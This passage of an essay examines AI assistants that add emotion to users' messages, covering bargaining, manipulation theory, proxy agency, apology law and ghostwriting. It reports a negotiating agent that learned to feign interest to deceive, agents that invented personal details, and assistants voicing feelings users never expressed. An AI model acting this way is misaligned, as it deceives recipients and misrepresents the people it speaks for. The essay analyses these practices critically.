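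Kant's leniency towards polite untruths doesn't extend to the job letter either, because he was asking about untruths told solely out of politeness, and an applicant also wants the job. Specific claims are worse than general enthusiasm. "I have admired your research for years" gives the recruiter a reason to prefer this applicant, and if an assistant made it up and the applicant let it stand, the applicant is lying on almost any definition. As more applicants use assistants, even true claims of this sort lose their value as evidence. Chen and Chen cite a 2025 study by Galdin and Silbert on how written applications stop working as signals once they are easy to generate. An applicant who really has admired the research would then need another way to show it.

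## Emotion added to gain an advantage

An assistant may add false admiration to a job letter unasked, but in bargaining, users sometimes want the assistant to fake emotion. Suppose a user would happily pay the $200 asking price for a used guitar but tells an assistant to get the price down however it can. The assistant writes to the seller, "I'm honestly so disappointed. I'd fallen in love with this guitar, but I can't go above $150." The seller feels bad and accepts $160.

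The user can't complain that the message misrepresents them, because they authorised whatever would work. (If they had typed "act disappointed", the disappointment wouldn't count as added, but it would be just as false.) But the seller never agreed to anything, and has lost $40 partly because of a feeling that nobody had. The user's permission covers only what the assistant does in the user's name, and can't make the seller's belief true. It also makes deception easier to prove, because the user wanted to sway the seller and didn't mind how.

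The instruction "however you can" plausibly covers expressing disappointment about a guitar, but even the user who gave it could fairly object after learning that the assistant had invented a sick child.

### Whether a feigned feeling manipulates

Many people would call the guitar message manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) starts from the common view that manipulation differs from both rational persuasion and coercion. Many kinds of influence fit that description, and philosophers have tried to narrow it in several ways.

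Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The altered smiles in the video-dating experiment fit the definition well, because the daters couldn't see the change. The guitar seller sees the disappointment and may well guess that the buyer hopes it will lower the price, so the only thing hidden is that the disappointment is fake. That is probably enough to count as hidden influence, since Noggle lists deception among the cases this account handles well. The account has more trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious to their target and still seem manipulative.

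Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, that definition covers an imaginary subliminal advertisement that works perfectly, but not the guitar message. The seller reasons sensibly, though from a false premise, that a disappointed buyer might walk away and that $160 is better than nothing.

A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to sway people's guesses of how many jelly beans were in a jar. People were influenced more when the robot said "it would make me happy" if they used its guess than when it told them what its vision system had counted, although its happiness has no bearing on the number of beans. A seller who drops the price out of pity is in a similar position. But dressing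 up for an interview is also a non-rational influence, and few people would call that manipulation. Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. He thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly, which is what the assistant did to the seller.

Feigned emotion fits most easily into accounts that treat manipulation as trickery. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Feigned disappointment gives the seller a false belief about the buyer and guilt over a feeling the buyer doesn't have. It also violates the political theorist Keith Dowding's proposed conditions for ideal democratic persuasion, which rule out appealing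 to any emotion the persuader doesn't share.

A seller who suspects that a buyer is feigning anger may still give in just to end the unpleasantness. Philosophers who think of manipulation as pressure would count this as manipulation, so an emotional signal can manipulate a recipient without deceiving them.

An agent can also pick up these tactics without anyone planning it. *AI Deception* (2023) recounts how a negotiating system that Meta researchers trained in 2017 learned to feign interest in items it wasn't trying to get, so it could later pretend to compromise by giving them up. The researchers wrote that it had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (2021) warns that agents that learn from records of human bargaining may learn to manipulate emotions in the same way.

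If manipulation requires intent, such systems may not manipulate anyone. Noggle describes several ways around this problem. One is to call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation. This seems the most useful answer when a company rewards its agents for good prices and ignores how they get them, because it identifies someone who could have acted differently.

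### What people would let an agent do

Well before language models could negotiate, researchers were studying how far people would let software go on their behalf. In 2018, Celso de Melo and colleagues reported that people who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. One explanation is that people think more about fairness when they give instructions in advance than when they decide in the moment. If so, people who could set their agent's level of honesty might choose to make it honest.

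In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) had reason to doubt this, because people often instruct human representatives, such as lawyers, to behave less than ethically. They asked participants to rate 17 bargaining tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The negative emotional tactics include strategically expressing anger to extract concessions and seeming very disappointed with how things are going. The positive ones include getting the opponent to think the agent likes them personally. The table gives average ratings from three studies of American online workers.

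| Tactics | Study 1 (741 people) | Study 2 (173) | Study 3 (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining, such as extreme opening demands | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Withholding information | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Positive emotion | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Misrepresentation | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Negative emotion | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

People were much more willing to authorise friendliness than anger. Mell and colleagues class negative emotion as deception, along with misrepresentation and withholding, but positive emotion as a way of building rapport. This distinction is hard to defend for tactics such as making the opponent think the agent cares about their welfare. If nobody does, the opponent is just as mistaken as one who believes fake anger, and might not even be on their guard.

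In the first study, participants who imagined programming an agent endorsed deceptive tactics more than those who imagined negotiating for themselves (4.17 compared with 3.86), which seems to conflict with de Melo's result. The second study, which was smaller, found a similar gap (4.00 compared with 3.74), but it wasn't statistically significant. Both lines of research could be right, since someone may want their agent to reach a fair split and still be happy for it to feign displeasure during the negotiation.

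The third study also tested whether showing emotion improves an agent's results. Participants spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with what they believed was another person's agent. The researchers varied the agent's offers (tough or fair) separately from its manner (nice or nasty). Nasty agents were rude and often showed anger, while nice ones were polite and showed sadness instead. Tough agents earned 36.6 points on average and fair ones 32.0, but manner made no detectable difference to anyone's points.

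This test isolates the effect of emotion fairly well, because the agents used the same strategy for their offers whichever feelings they showed. But the agents used stock phrases and an animated face, and Mell and colleagues cite earlier work in which negative emotion was effective. In *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018), some agents that used advanced information-gathering or emotional displays outscored their opponents, though we can't tell from this how much the displays contributed.

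Participants rated the tactics again after negotiating. Endorsement of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among those who had faced a fair agent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who had faced a tough one. The rise wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' changes was. Mell and colleagues, quoted in The Psychologist, concluded that designers who shy away from deceptive agents could end up with "unsatisfied users". A company whose competitors sell more ruthless agents would presumably also feel pressure to offer deceptive ones.

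### Language models that bargain

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for bargaining agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

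Warm agents reached more deals and left the other side more satisfied, but they got less from each deal, while dominant agents got more. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, the extra deals left warm agents better off overall. The warmer an agent's instructions, the more often it expressed gratitude (r = 0.67). Satisfaction ratings from people who negotiated with the agents correlated with those from other agents (r = 0.54), so warmth may well work on humans too.

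However, the study doesn't separate the effect of warmer language from the effect of making more concessions. An agent told to be sympathetic may thank people more and also concede more, and either could explain the extra deals.

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had buyer and seller agents bargain over 350 real products. They told each agent to show anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness, or assigned it no emotion, and tested all 36 combinations with five older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations, buyers with no assigned emotion in 15% and happy buyers in 29%. These rates look low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so the right outcome was no deal. When happy buyers did reach a deal, they got 10% off the retail price, compared with 17% for fearful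 buyers.

Sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers, but those buyers still rejected the offers and walked away from 87% of the negotiations. A person who feigns anger to get a discount still takes the discount, but these agents seem to have acted as if they really were angry. The pattern was much the same when the instructions named the emotion without describing how to behave. A user who authorises a show of anger might therefore get an agent that turns down good offers.

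None of these agents acted for a real person, so their gratitude and anger couldn't misrepresent anyone's feelings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained over the office messaging system without checking back with anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the actual goods.

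At least one agent invented a personal detail to explain a late reply. While arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it wrote that "life got busy with moving into my new place". The invented move also works as a small appeal for sympathy. Anthropic calls the details in this exchange confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the role of a human chatting online.

Invented feelings are harder to identify. A buyer's agent wrote that it loved the look of a painting and that "spooky art is totally my thing". That enthusiasm may or may not have come from the buyer's interview. Anthropic didn't count such remarks, so the trial shows that agents sometimes make things up about their users, but not how often.

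Another employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, down on his luck, who would be much happier if he could have the item. Playing the part, the agent wiped away a tear, took off its hat and bought a folding bike for $65, after the seller had suggested around $75. The sadness was added for effect, but probably no one mistook it for Rowan's own.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or for how much. The choice of model mattered more. Sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more for the same item than those represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People represented by Haiku rated their deals just as fair.

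### Whether bluffing is part of the game

The buyer of the guitar might reply that haggling has its own rules, under which everyone expects the other side to hide what it really wants and is free to do the same. A feigned feeling would then be an ordinary move, whether a person or software makes it. According to Mell and colleagues, some negotiators and ethicists regard emotional manipulation as acceptable and expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives this defence some support. Noggle finds it reasonable to think that trickery in games and athletic contests isn't wrong at all, and Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which differ from one relationship to another.

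Feigned emotion can work even on people who expect it, so the defence doesn't only excuse it where it is useless. Poker players expect bluffs and still fall for them, because some big bets are backed by strong hands and they can't tell which. Experienced negotiators may treat anger the same way, accepting the risk of being fooled in return for the chance to fool others. If so, it is hard to see what complaint they have when they are fooled.

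It is less clear whether negotiators accept feigned emotion. Mell's participants were comfortable with an agent that hides its bottom line, but on average they rated negative emotion below the middle of the scale, about as low as misrepresentation. If the rules are whatever negotiators accept, fake anger comes close to breaking them. Fake friendliness scored much higher, but participants were rating what they would authorise, not what they would tolerate from someone else. In the first two studies, more experienced negotiators also endorsed deception more, so they may be following rules that newcomers don't know about and haven't accepted.

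Expressing a feeling also affects a seller differently from naming a price. "I can't go above $150" is a familiar opening, and the seller can answer it with a counteroffer. A seller who knocks off $40 after hearing "I'd fallen in love with this guitar" thinks they are doing the buyer a favour, so the rules of haggling don't cover the discount. Nor do they cover friendliness that has to last beyond the deal, since a tenant who believes the landlord likes them may rely on that goodwill when the boiler breaks.

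The defence is weaker still if the seller doesn't know that an AI wrote the message. Luca and colleagues instructed their buyer agents to open the conversation without revealing that they were automated, and a commercial agent could easily do the same. People who agree to bargain with other people, who get tired or embarrassed and often can't keep up an act, haven't agreed to bargain with software that can test thousands of sad messages and keep the ones that bring in the most money. They also might not notice that they were losing, since Project Deal's participants didn't. Telling the seller about the AI would help, but the seller might still believe that the human buyer was heartbroken about the guitar.

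If the seller also has an agent, perhaps no person ever reads the message. Then nobody is misled, but the seller can still lose $40 if their agent lowers the price in response to disappointment, as a soft-hearted person would. The seller's strongest complaint might then be about their own agent.

### When warmth costs nothing to produce

When one buyer's agent feigns disappointment, one seller loses some money. If every buyer's agent does it, sellers will stop taking disappointment seriously, which will hurt buyers who really are disappointed. Warm apologies have the same problem. The best evidence of how it develops in a real market concerns effort rather than emotion.

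Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, which drew 2.7 million written applications between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to its job, and they measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

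After ChatGPT arrived, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications carried no information about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower wages roughly made up for weaker workers. The loss fell mostly on workers, especially the able ones. Real applications may still carry some information about ability, which would make the actual effect smaller.

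The mechanism depends on able workers finding it easier to tailor than others do. Some expressions of warmth are likewise easier for people who feel it. A friend who is fond of you remembers your exam without trying, while an indifferent acquaintance would have to make a note of it. An assistant that reads the calendar and writes "Good luck tomorrow!" removes that difference in effort, so the finding probably applies to this kind of thoughtfulness too.

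It carries over less well to bare phrases like "so disappointed", which never took any effort to type. If sellers could learn anything from them, it was probably because most people feel uncomfortable lying to a stranger. Assistants may weaken that discomfort as well, since Mell's first study suggests that people are readier to deceive through an agent than in person. Galdin and Silbert could check applications against completed jobs, but no record exists of which buyers were truly disappointed, so nobody can measure how much the phrase used to convey or how much of that it has lost.

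Anger may stay meaningful for longer than warm words. An angry buyer risks losing the deal whoever writes the message, and Luca's angry buyers nearly always lost it, so buyers still have a reason not to fake anger. Warm words carry hardly any risk, so sellers who want to know whether a buyer means them will have to look at something else, such as whether a buyer who claims to love a guitar will pay the asking price.

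## Does added emotion misrepresent the person it speaks for?

The guitar buyer told the assistant to get the price down however it could, and so has little reason to complain that it expressed disappointment. The user who typed "Can't make Thursday. Friday?" gave no such permission. That user could object to the assistant adding "I was really looking forward to Thursday!" even if the recipient enjoyed reading it, nobody lost money and the sentence was true. How strong that objection is depends on what it takes to speak for somebody.

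### Who chose the feeling

In conversation, the same person usually decides what to say, puts it into words and says it, but the sociologist Erving Goffman noticed that different people often do these jobs. In *Footing* (1979), he divided the speaker into three roles. *What do we know about the world?* (2013), a collection of papers on rhetoric, quotes his definitions. The *animator* produces the utterance. The *author* has selected "the sentiments that are being expressed" and the words for them. The *principal* is the person "whose position is established by the words". When a press officer reads out a minister's statement, the press officer is the animator, the minister is the principal, and the author may be a speechwriter.

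Goffman's author chooses both the sentiment and the words. With an AI assistant, different parties can make those two choices.

| Situation | Who chose the feeling | Who chose the words | Whose feeling the recipient takes it to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types "So sorry, can't make Thursday" | User | User | User's |
| The user types "tell them I'm so sorry" and the assistant writes the apology | User | Assistant | User's |
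| The user types "Can't make Thursday. Friday?" and the assistant adds regret | Assistant | Mostly the assistant | User's |

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig uses the term *proxy agency* for arrangements in which one person's act counts, in the right circumstances, as another's. If you give someone a power of attorney to sell your house, you sell it when they sign. A spokesperson's words can count as the principal's in a similar way. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig requires that the principal has authorised the spokesperson and that the audience knows about the arrangement. In the simplest case, the spokesperson gets a fixed message, and Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, holds that only delivering that message counts as an announcement by those who supplied it.

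Spokespeople don't have to believe what they say. When Richard Nixon's spokesman issued a denial on his behalf, he may well have thought it was false, but on Ludwig's account any lie was Nixon's. The spokesman only had to believe that he was saying what Nixon wanted to say. By that standard, an assistant apologizing about Thursday needs good reason to think that the user wants to say sorry, but it doesn't need to be sorry itself.

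Most spokespeople have some freedom in what they say, and Ludwig compares them to ghostwriters, who learn the principal's views and then choose the words. People attribute the gist of what such a spokesperson says to the principal, but not every detail. In 2017, Sean Spicer, speaking for the Trump administration, claimed that even Hitler hadn't used chemical weapons, and nobody took the administration to be committed to that claim. Principals can disavow anything off script, and any detail more specific than what they had in mind.

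The user in the Thursday example might like to do the same, since the gist was "not Thursday, maybe Friday" and the assistant made up the regret. But the reporters knew that Spicer was a spokesman. The recipient of the Thursday message thinks the user typed it, so has no reason to separate the gist from the details. Wang and Luppi call this arrangement a *covert triad*, because it looks like two people talking but a third party, known to only one of them, is helping to write the messages. On Ludwig's account, a hidden assistant isn't really a spokesperson. Like a spokesperson, it may say the wrong thing, but the user doesn't have the usual remedy when it does.

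### Permission, appearances and approval

The law has long dealt with representatives who overstep their authority, but its rules don't strictly apply to an AI assistant. Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook on agency law that a computer program can't legally be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to act under the principal's control. The legal concepts still help to separate questions that are easy to confuse.

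Agents have *actual authority*, or real permission, when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants them to act as they do. This definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this permission can be stated expressly or implied by the circumstances, custom or the agent's position.

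Under *apparent authority*, an agent's act can bind a principal who never gave permission if the principal's words or conduct suggest that the agent has permission and a third party reasonably relies on that.

*Ratification* is approval after the event, and it gives an act the same effect as if the principal had authorised it beforehand.

Actual authority concerns the user and the assistant, while apparent authority concerns the user and the recipient. A shop manager who agrees to a discount that the owner has forbidden may bind the owner to the deal and still deserve a reprimand. Similarly, the Thursday message came from the user's own account, so the recipient can fairly believe that the user is sorry, and the user can fairly be annoyed with the assistant for saying so.

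### The argument from authority

The argument that added emotion misrepresents the principal runs as follows:

1. An intermediary may express in someone's name only what that person has authorised.
2. A request to send a message doesn't authorise the intermediary to express new feelings.
3. An intermediary that adds a feeling on its own initiative therefore expresses something in the principal's name without authority.
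4. So it misrepresents the principal, even if the feeling is harmless or flattering.

Ludwig's account supports the first premise, as does Garcia-Godinez's argument in *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) that proxy agency requires authorisation. Garcia-Godinez doesn't count killing someone on another person's orders as killing by proxy, because nobody can authorise a crime. Causing someone to act is therefore different from acting through them. A user who switches on an assistant causes whatever it writes, but doesn't necessarily authorise it.

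The argument doesn't depend on harm. Ludwig distinguishes speaking *in* behalf of someone (in their interests) from speaking *on* their behalf (as their representative). A friend who tells your boss how much you love your job may be doing you a favour, but you would probably still mind if they did it from your email account.

Adding a true feeling can also misrepresent the user. Suppose a user is secretly in love with a colleague, and an assistant that can read the user's messages works this out. It ends a note to the colleague about the budget with "I love working late when it's with you." The sentence is true, but the colleague will also conclude that the user decided to say it, which is false. This may be worse for the user than an invented feeling.

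### What a good secretary may add

The second premise is too strong. An employer who told a secretary to "write to Harris and say no" expected the secretary to thank Mr Harris and express regret, so the secretary had implied authority to add the regret. Lumen Learning, an online course provider, explains that the law recognises this kind of permission because using an agent would be inefficient if every duty had to be described in full. Agents may therefore do whatever is incidental to a task or reasonably necessary for it.

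Open Casebook's *Agency Law* uses a car repair to explore the limits of an agent's authority. Someone you ask to fix your brakes clearly doesn't need permission to use a half-inch socket, can probably order parts, and certainly can't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

"Kind regards" is like the socket. A "sorry" in a cancellation is more like the parts, since the message could do without it but most people would expect it. "I was really looking forward to Thursday" is harder to justify as part of the job, because an assistant can politely move a meeting without claiming anything about how the user felt. A more accurate second premise would be that a request to send a message authorises the courtesies the occasion calls for, including some that mention feelings, but not claims about what this particular user feels.

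The comparison with a secretary also overstates how well the assistant knows its user. A good secretary knew the employer well enough to tell whether "I regret" would sound odd coming from them. An assistant that relies on what most people write may make a brusque user sound warm in a way that baffles the user's friends. Its authority to add emotion depends on what this particular principal has conveyed, including through years of terse emails.

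Assistants can also change the customs that are supposed to limit them. If millions of people let their assistants write "I'm so sorry" in every cancellation, recipients will come to expect it, and it will be easier to argue that the next person implicitly authorized their assistant to write it. Secretaries presumably influenced the customs of business letters too, but no single company employed most of them.

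### What pressing "send" is worth

If the user reads the line about looking forward to Thursday, thinks about it and presses "send", the argument no longer applies, because the user has adopted the words. This is more like signing a typed letter than ratification in the strict legal sense, which approves something already done. The legal standard for ratification is still a useful guide to what real approval involves. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from an American appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, on the Californian equivalent, quotes a ruling that ratification doesn't bind principals who lack knowledge of "all the material facts".

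Skimming a draft doesn't meet that standard. Someone who asks an assistant to fix the spelling may not notice that the draft has also become apologetic. But people often commit themselves to things they haven't read, and Ludwig mentions that we can accept a contract without reading the fine print. Both points seem right, but they concern different relationships. The recipient can hold the sender to the message because the sender had a chance to read it, but the company behind the assistant can't treat the sender's click as proof that they wanted to sound apologetic.

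Clicking send may be weak evidence that a user approves of the emotion an assistant added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant adds feeling to 100 drafts, and the user would approve of 60 of the additions if they thought about it. A user who reads carefully catches 36 of the other 40 and sends 64 drafts, 60 of which (94%) say what they want to say. A user who skims catches only 4 and sends 96 drafts, 60 of which (about 63%) do. That is barely above the 60% of additions that were acceptable before any review, so the skimmer's decision to send a draft is almost no evidence that they approve of it.

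The essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that even careful readers may send a draft that doesn't sound like them. They may be busy and find the draft good enough.

When an agent sends messages without review, the user can approve them only afterward. Ludwig suggests that silence may count as endorsement, but only if the principal clearly knows what the spokesperson said and has had a chance to disavow it. A user who reads the sent message that evening and doesn't object has arguably endorsed it, but a user who never opens the sent folder hasn't, and neither has one whose agent makes a phone call and reports only the outcome.

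Ludwig's discussion of investments suggests a limit to authorising regret in advance. If you let someone manage your money, you count as buying the shares they choose, but you don't buy them intentionally. Similarly, a user who gives an AI a standing instruction to sound sorry would have apologised to this friend without ever intending to apologise to them. That may be fine for a lunch, but for a serious offence it would leave out most of what the friend wanted.

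### What the user would have felt

An assistant that says the user is sorry about Thursday can misrepresent them even if they would have felt sorry after a minute's thought. They might have felt sorry and still preferred a plain message. The recipient will also assume that the user gave some thought to the inconvenience, though they didn't.

The law restricts acting for people based on guesses about what they would want. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the law recognises agency without the principal's consent only in narrow circumstances, such as agency of necessity, which typically covers emergencies. Routine tasks such as rescheduling lunch would not normally qualify. The defence that the principal would have wanted the added emotion is more persuasive for people who can't review or express anything for themselves.

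A better version of the defence is that the draft itself can prompt the minute of thought. *Rewriting the Self* offers some evidence of how people respond to an AI system's version of their own feelings. In summer 2024, the researchers asked 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, to write about a stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account, still in the first person, to present the experience more constructively. Participants rated their emotions and the text before and after seeing the new version.

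| Rating | Average change | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1–5) | −0.61 | 61% fell |
| Intensity of emotion (1–10) | −1.39 | 75% fell |
| Positive emotion (1–5) | +0.05 | 32% rose, 29% fell |
| Text fits who I am now (1–5) | −1.29 | 68% fell |
| Text fits who I want to be (1–5) | +0.61 | 54% rose |
| Text feels like my own (1–5) | −1.93 | 79% fell |

Most participants felt less bad after reading the new version, but most also felt that it was less their own. Reading a text may therefore change how people feel without making them accept it as theirs. The study had no comparison group, so some of the relief may have come from writing the account or from the passing of time. The texts also weren't messages to anyone else, and the rewriting was meant to ease the students' own distress. That is quite different from adding regret to someone's message cancelling lunch.

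The interviews show why people accept or resist such words. One participant said the word "beneficial" made her see a past relationship in a way she hadn't considered. Another objected to a sentence that had her commit to embracing her identity, because she wasn't confident enough to say that out loud. She felt that the AI was "putting words in my mouth", but she was open to suggestions from a voice that didn't pretend to be her. This suggests that an assistant may help users find out what they feel more by asking "Were you looking forward to it?" than by writing the answer for them.

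One person in Wang and Luppi's collection couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until they typed it out and ChatGPT asked a question in return. Wang and Luppi also cite a worry from Tseng and Liang's research that AI can convince people they "feel more or less than they really do". An assistant has no authority to add an apology the person never expressed, even if reading the draft prompts real regret. The assistant's guess may have shaped the regret that seems to confirm it.

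### What the words can commit the user to

An added feeling can embarrass the user and also create legal risk. Suppose a driver types "Are you OK? Here are my insurance details" after a collision, and the assistant adds "I'm so sorry, I feel terrible about this." The other driver's lawyer might present the apology as an admission of fault.

Many places have passed apology laws to prevent this, but the protection varies:

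- **California** keeps expressions of sympathy for people hurt in an accident out of evidence in civil cases, but not statements of fault that come with them. "I'm so sorry you were hurt" is protected, while "I should have been looking" isn't.
- **England and Wales** provide, in the Compensation Act 2006, that an apology doesn't "of itself" amount to an admission of negligence. A court can still consider what else the message says.
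- **Ontario's** Apology Act of 2009 protects apologies in civil cases even when they admit fault.

An assistant that only adds "sorry" will therefore often do no legal damage. The risk is greater when it explains what the user is sorry for to make the apology more convincing, because an explanation can easily become an admission. California's rule also wouldn't cover a supplier whose assistant apologises for a late delivery, since nobody was hurt.

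Recipients can also take enthusiasm as acceptance. Courts generally judge an agreement by how a reasonable person would read the messages, not by what the sender felt. In 2017, an Israeli small claims court ordered a couple to pay a landlord 8,000 shekels after they answered his advertisement with a text full of cheerful emojis, including dancers and a champagne bottle, and later stopped replying. The judge found no contract but said the emojis had led the landlord to rely on their wish to rent the flat. In 2023, a judge in Saskatchewan held that a farmer had accepted a contract to sell flax by replying with a thumbs-up emoji.

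People who write their own messages choose their own emojis, but an assistant can add emotion its user never expressed. If a user types "Got the contract, will read it tonight", the assistant might send "Got the contract, can't wait to get started!" The user could object that software wrote the enthusiasm, but would probably struggle to convince the other side after letting it send messages from their account.

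When the added feeling is affection, the damage is usually social. An assistant might turn "Thanks for the lift" into "Thanks for the lift, I always love spending time with you xx", and the colleague might take this as an invitation to ask the user out. The message doesn't amount to consent, but the user now has to turn down someone who feels encouraged, or admit that the AI assistant wrote it.

Letting users disavow whatever their assistants add would be unfair to recipients. Ludwig describes how a spokesperson who switches between speaking personally and officially lets the principal decide afterwards which remarks counted. A user could likewise mean every word of a flirtatious message, then blame the assistant if it went badly. *Rewriting the Self* mentions earlier research in which people blamed the AI when communication failed.

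### "The feelings are mine"

People who use AI for dating most often have chatbots draft messages to potential matches and interpret the messages they receive, according to *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Deccan Chronicle. Many of the users Wang and Luppi quote defend the practice by separating the feeling from the wording. "The feelings are mine," one wrote, and another compared using AI to picking out a nice greeting card.

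Others reject the separation. One person argued that if you need AI to write your apology, "it isn't really coming from you". A wife discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. Wang and Luppi explain this reaction by noting that saying the words is part of apologising or declaring love, so someone who delegates the words may seem to have delegated some of the apology.

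People's views may depend partly on whether they sent or received the message. The collection includes 62 accounts from people who used AI and only 26 from partners who received the results. Partners who found out reacted negatively far more often than positively. Among the exceptions was a woman who was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but decided that it showed "he cared".

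The two sides disagree about who has to write the words, but both think the feeling has to be the sender's. Neither view supports an assistant adding a feeling nobody mentioned, and people who think even the wording should be the sender's own would presumably object more strongly.

Some users are uneasy about having AI write their personal messages. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a confession box that the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park for people's AI secrets. One confession read, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." In experiments with imagined scenarios, Danielle Hass of Kennesaw State University found that people felt guilty about using AI for personal messages, mainly because it felt dishonest. Those who had used AI before felt just as guilty as those who hadn't.

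That is better evidence about deceiving recipients than about misrepresenting users. The users who felt guilty had chosen to use AI and felt bad about the other person. They weren't complaining that an assistant had attributed feelings to them that they hadn't expressed, although people who never read their drafts closely might not know if it had.

### Comparison with ghostwriting

Human ghostwriting, which many people accept, is the strongest precedent for letting an assistant choose the words. Politicians deliver speeches that others wrote, including speeches about grief, and few listeners feel deceived. The audience knows that speechwriters exist. The politician has normally read the speech and could have changed it, and their voice and face during delivery give listeners some further evidence of what they feel.

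Ghostwriting becomes less acceptable when the supposed author takes too little part. In 2004, families of soldiers killed in Iraq were angry that the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had used a machine to sign his letters of condolence to them. Rumsfeld said he had approved the letters and promised to sign them himself from then on. Few relatives can have expected him to write over a thousand letters alone, but they did expect him to give each one some attention.

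Greeting cards are a similar case. Someone else wrote "With deepest sympathy", but the buyer chose that card over "Thinking of you". In Goffman's terms, the buyer selected the sentiment, though not the words. A user who chooses between three drafts with different tones does much the same, but a user who gets a single warm draft by default has chosen very little.

Ludwig's ghostwriter also begins by finding out what the principal thinks. A ghostwriter who didn't know how a client felt about Thursday could ask. An AI assistant could ask too, but a user who typed four words to save time may not want to answer questions about them.

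## People who cannot express or check the emotion themselves

A user who types four words to save time could usually have typed more, but some people have to spell out their messages with eye movements or a single switch. *It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on AI in communication devices, reports that this can be as slow as two words a minute. At that speed, "Can't make Thursday. Friday?" takes two minutes, and adding "I'm so sorry, I was really looking forward to Thursday" would take another five. An assistant that adds nothing the principal did not express will never attribute to this person a feeling they don't have, but it will also leave out any feelings they had no time to type.

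The rule raises a different problem for people who speak through translation, because they can't judge the translated words. It is hardest to apply to the dead, who can't express anything new or object to what others express for them.

### Speaking through a device

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices speak for people whose illness or disability affects their speech. The user picks letters, words or symbols, and a synthetic voice reads out the result. Even a device that adds no emotion can mislead people about how its user feels. If a friend announces her engagement and the device answers "That's great" in a monotone, she may hear sarcasm or boredom. *It's Complicated* warns that voices without nuance lead listeners to misunderstand device users and misrepresent them. It also cites research in which slow replies gave conversation partners a worse impression of the user.

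The film critic Roger Ebert, who lost his voice to cancer, proposed in 2011 testing synthetic voices by whether they could tell a joke well enough to make people laugh. But not every user wants a more expressive voice. Stephen Hawking kept his robotic voice long after better ones were available because he had come to think of it as his own.

#### Suggested phrases

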